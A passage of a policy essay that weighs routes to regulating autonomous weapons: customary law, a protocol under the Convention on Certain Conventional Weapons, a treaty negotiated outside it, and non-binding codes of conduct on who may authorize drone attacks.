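Customary law could eventually bind states that sign no treaty. A customary rule forms only when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice has also given weight to the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects.

Authorization practice would struggle to meet these conditions. If ten armies limit their approvals to an hour because longer ones endanger their own troops, they haven't thereby accepted a legal duty to do so. A code described on its first page as not legally binding makes it harder for such a practice to become a duty. Secrecy is also a problem, because practice can hardly persuade states that don't know about it. Even if a rule forms, a state that consistently objected while it was forming is usually not bound by it.

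The record on nuclear weapons is discouraging. In 1996 the court found that the many General Assembly resolutions declaring their use illegal did not establish a customary ban, because so many states had voted against them or abstained. Only five states opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons in October, but they include three of the countries whose practice matters most.

Practice could affect the existing law sooner. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and what other armies manage to do helps show what is feasible. If most of them fit a working timer to every drone, a government that bought drones without one will find it much harder to argue that timers are impracticable, although its commander can still say that a timed approval was impossible that day. This requires no new rule, but armies have to make the practice public enough for a court or an inquiry to cite it.

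### A protocol, or a treaty made elsewhere

A CCW protocol would give the clearest result, but it needs agreement among states that disagree. The convention's members agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons, before any army had used them in war. But they last adopted a new protocol in 2003, and an attempt to agree one on cluster munitions failed in 2011.

Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of its members require the UN to convene a conference on a proposed protocol. Of the 128 members, 65 would be enough, and 70 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate. But states that said so in a speech may be less willing to force a conference over the objections of Russia and the US. The conference would also have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so the objectors might still block it.

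A treaty made elsewhere avoids the veto. It needs a determined group of governments to organize it, and enough others to make it worth joining. Canada led the process that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, about 14 months after inviting other states to join. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly is another possible forum. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, but the Assembly adopted it by a large majority within a week.

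Most participants at a conference in Vienna seemed to prefer this route for autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the CCW "a dead end". But supporters have hesitated to leave it. After the 2021 review conference failed, a campaigner expected countries such as New Zealand and Austria to start talks elsewhere, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). Five years later, both countries were among the seven still proposing a protocol inside the CCW.

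There is reason to hesitate over a treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers. The mine ban has influenced some states outside it, but the largest military powers still haven't joined and some members are leaving. The US signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. A treaty without the main producers could still bind their customers and allies if they joined. For instance, a NATO member bound by the treaty might refuse to put its drones under an American commander who used standing approvals, which would give the US a practical reason to discuss the rules.

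### Gradual codes and the fear of losing a treaty

Anderson and colleagues prefer to develop rules gradually, through existing law, national reviews and codes of conduct. They argue that autonomy arrives one function at a time, and that a system a human can override could probably be reprogrammed to be fully autonomous, so there is no clear line between what a ban would prohibit and what it would allow. Even a ban on "lethal decision making" would leave unclear whether it covered a crewed tank. A ban would also give an advantage to states that refused to join or cheated.

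They were right that autonomy would arrive step by step. Drones in Ukraine automated navigation first, then tracking, then target recognition. But in 2014 they expected genuine autonomy in weapons to remain rare for the foreseeable future, which would have given the gradual approach time to work. Twelve years later, Ukraine has tested drones that kill without a communications link, and armies still have no shared code on who may authorize such an attack, though they could have started writing one without Russia's consent.

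Campaigners fear, with reason, that a non-binding text would take the place of a treaty. Stop Killer Robots told states before the November conference to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol. In 2021 the US offered a non-binding code of conduct while rejecting a binding agreement (AFP, *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots*, 2021), and its proposal this year had the same aim. In the years since the Montreux Document, states have discussed a binding instrument on private military companies but haven't adopted one.

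Non-binding texts have also become the basis for treaties. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster the following April, states adopted a binding convention based on them. An agreed list of what an authorization must contain could likewise serve as the basis for a treaty after a disaster with an autonomous weapon, when governments would suddenly want rules and have little time to write them.

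We can't tell from these examples whether states would have negotiated a treaty on private military companies without Montreux. For autonomous weapons, there is little evidence that a code would displace a treaty, because Russia and the US have blocked negotiations without having a detailed code to point to. Campaigners have refused a code, but they haven't won a treaty either. The danger is greater among governments that now favour a treaty but might settle for something less demanding.

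Cottier proposes a code of conduct as an interim step that would guide the negotiators of a binding text. If the talks failed, European states would consider starting the work at the Council of Europe. A code on authorization could include a similar commitment to keep working for a protocol. This commitment would reassure campaigners, but the US would probably refuse to sign a code that included it. Other armed forces would then have to decide whether the code was worth adopting without the largest military in NATO.
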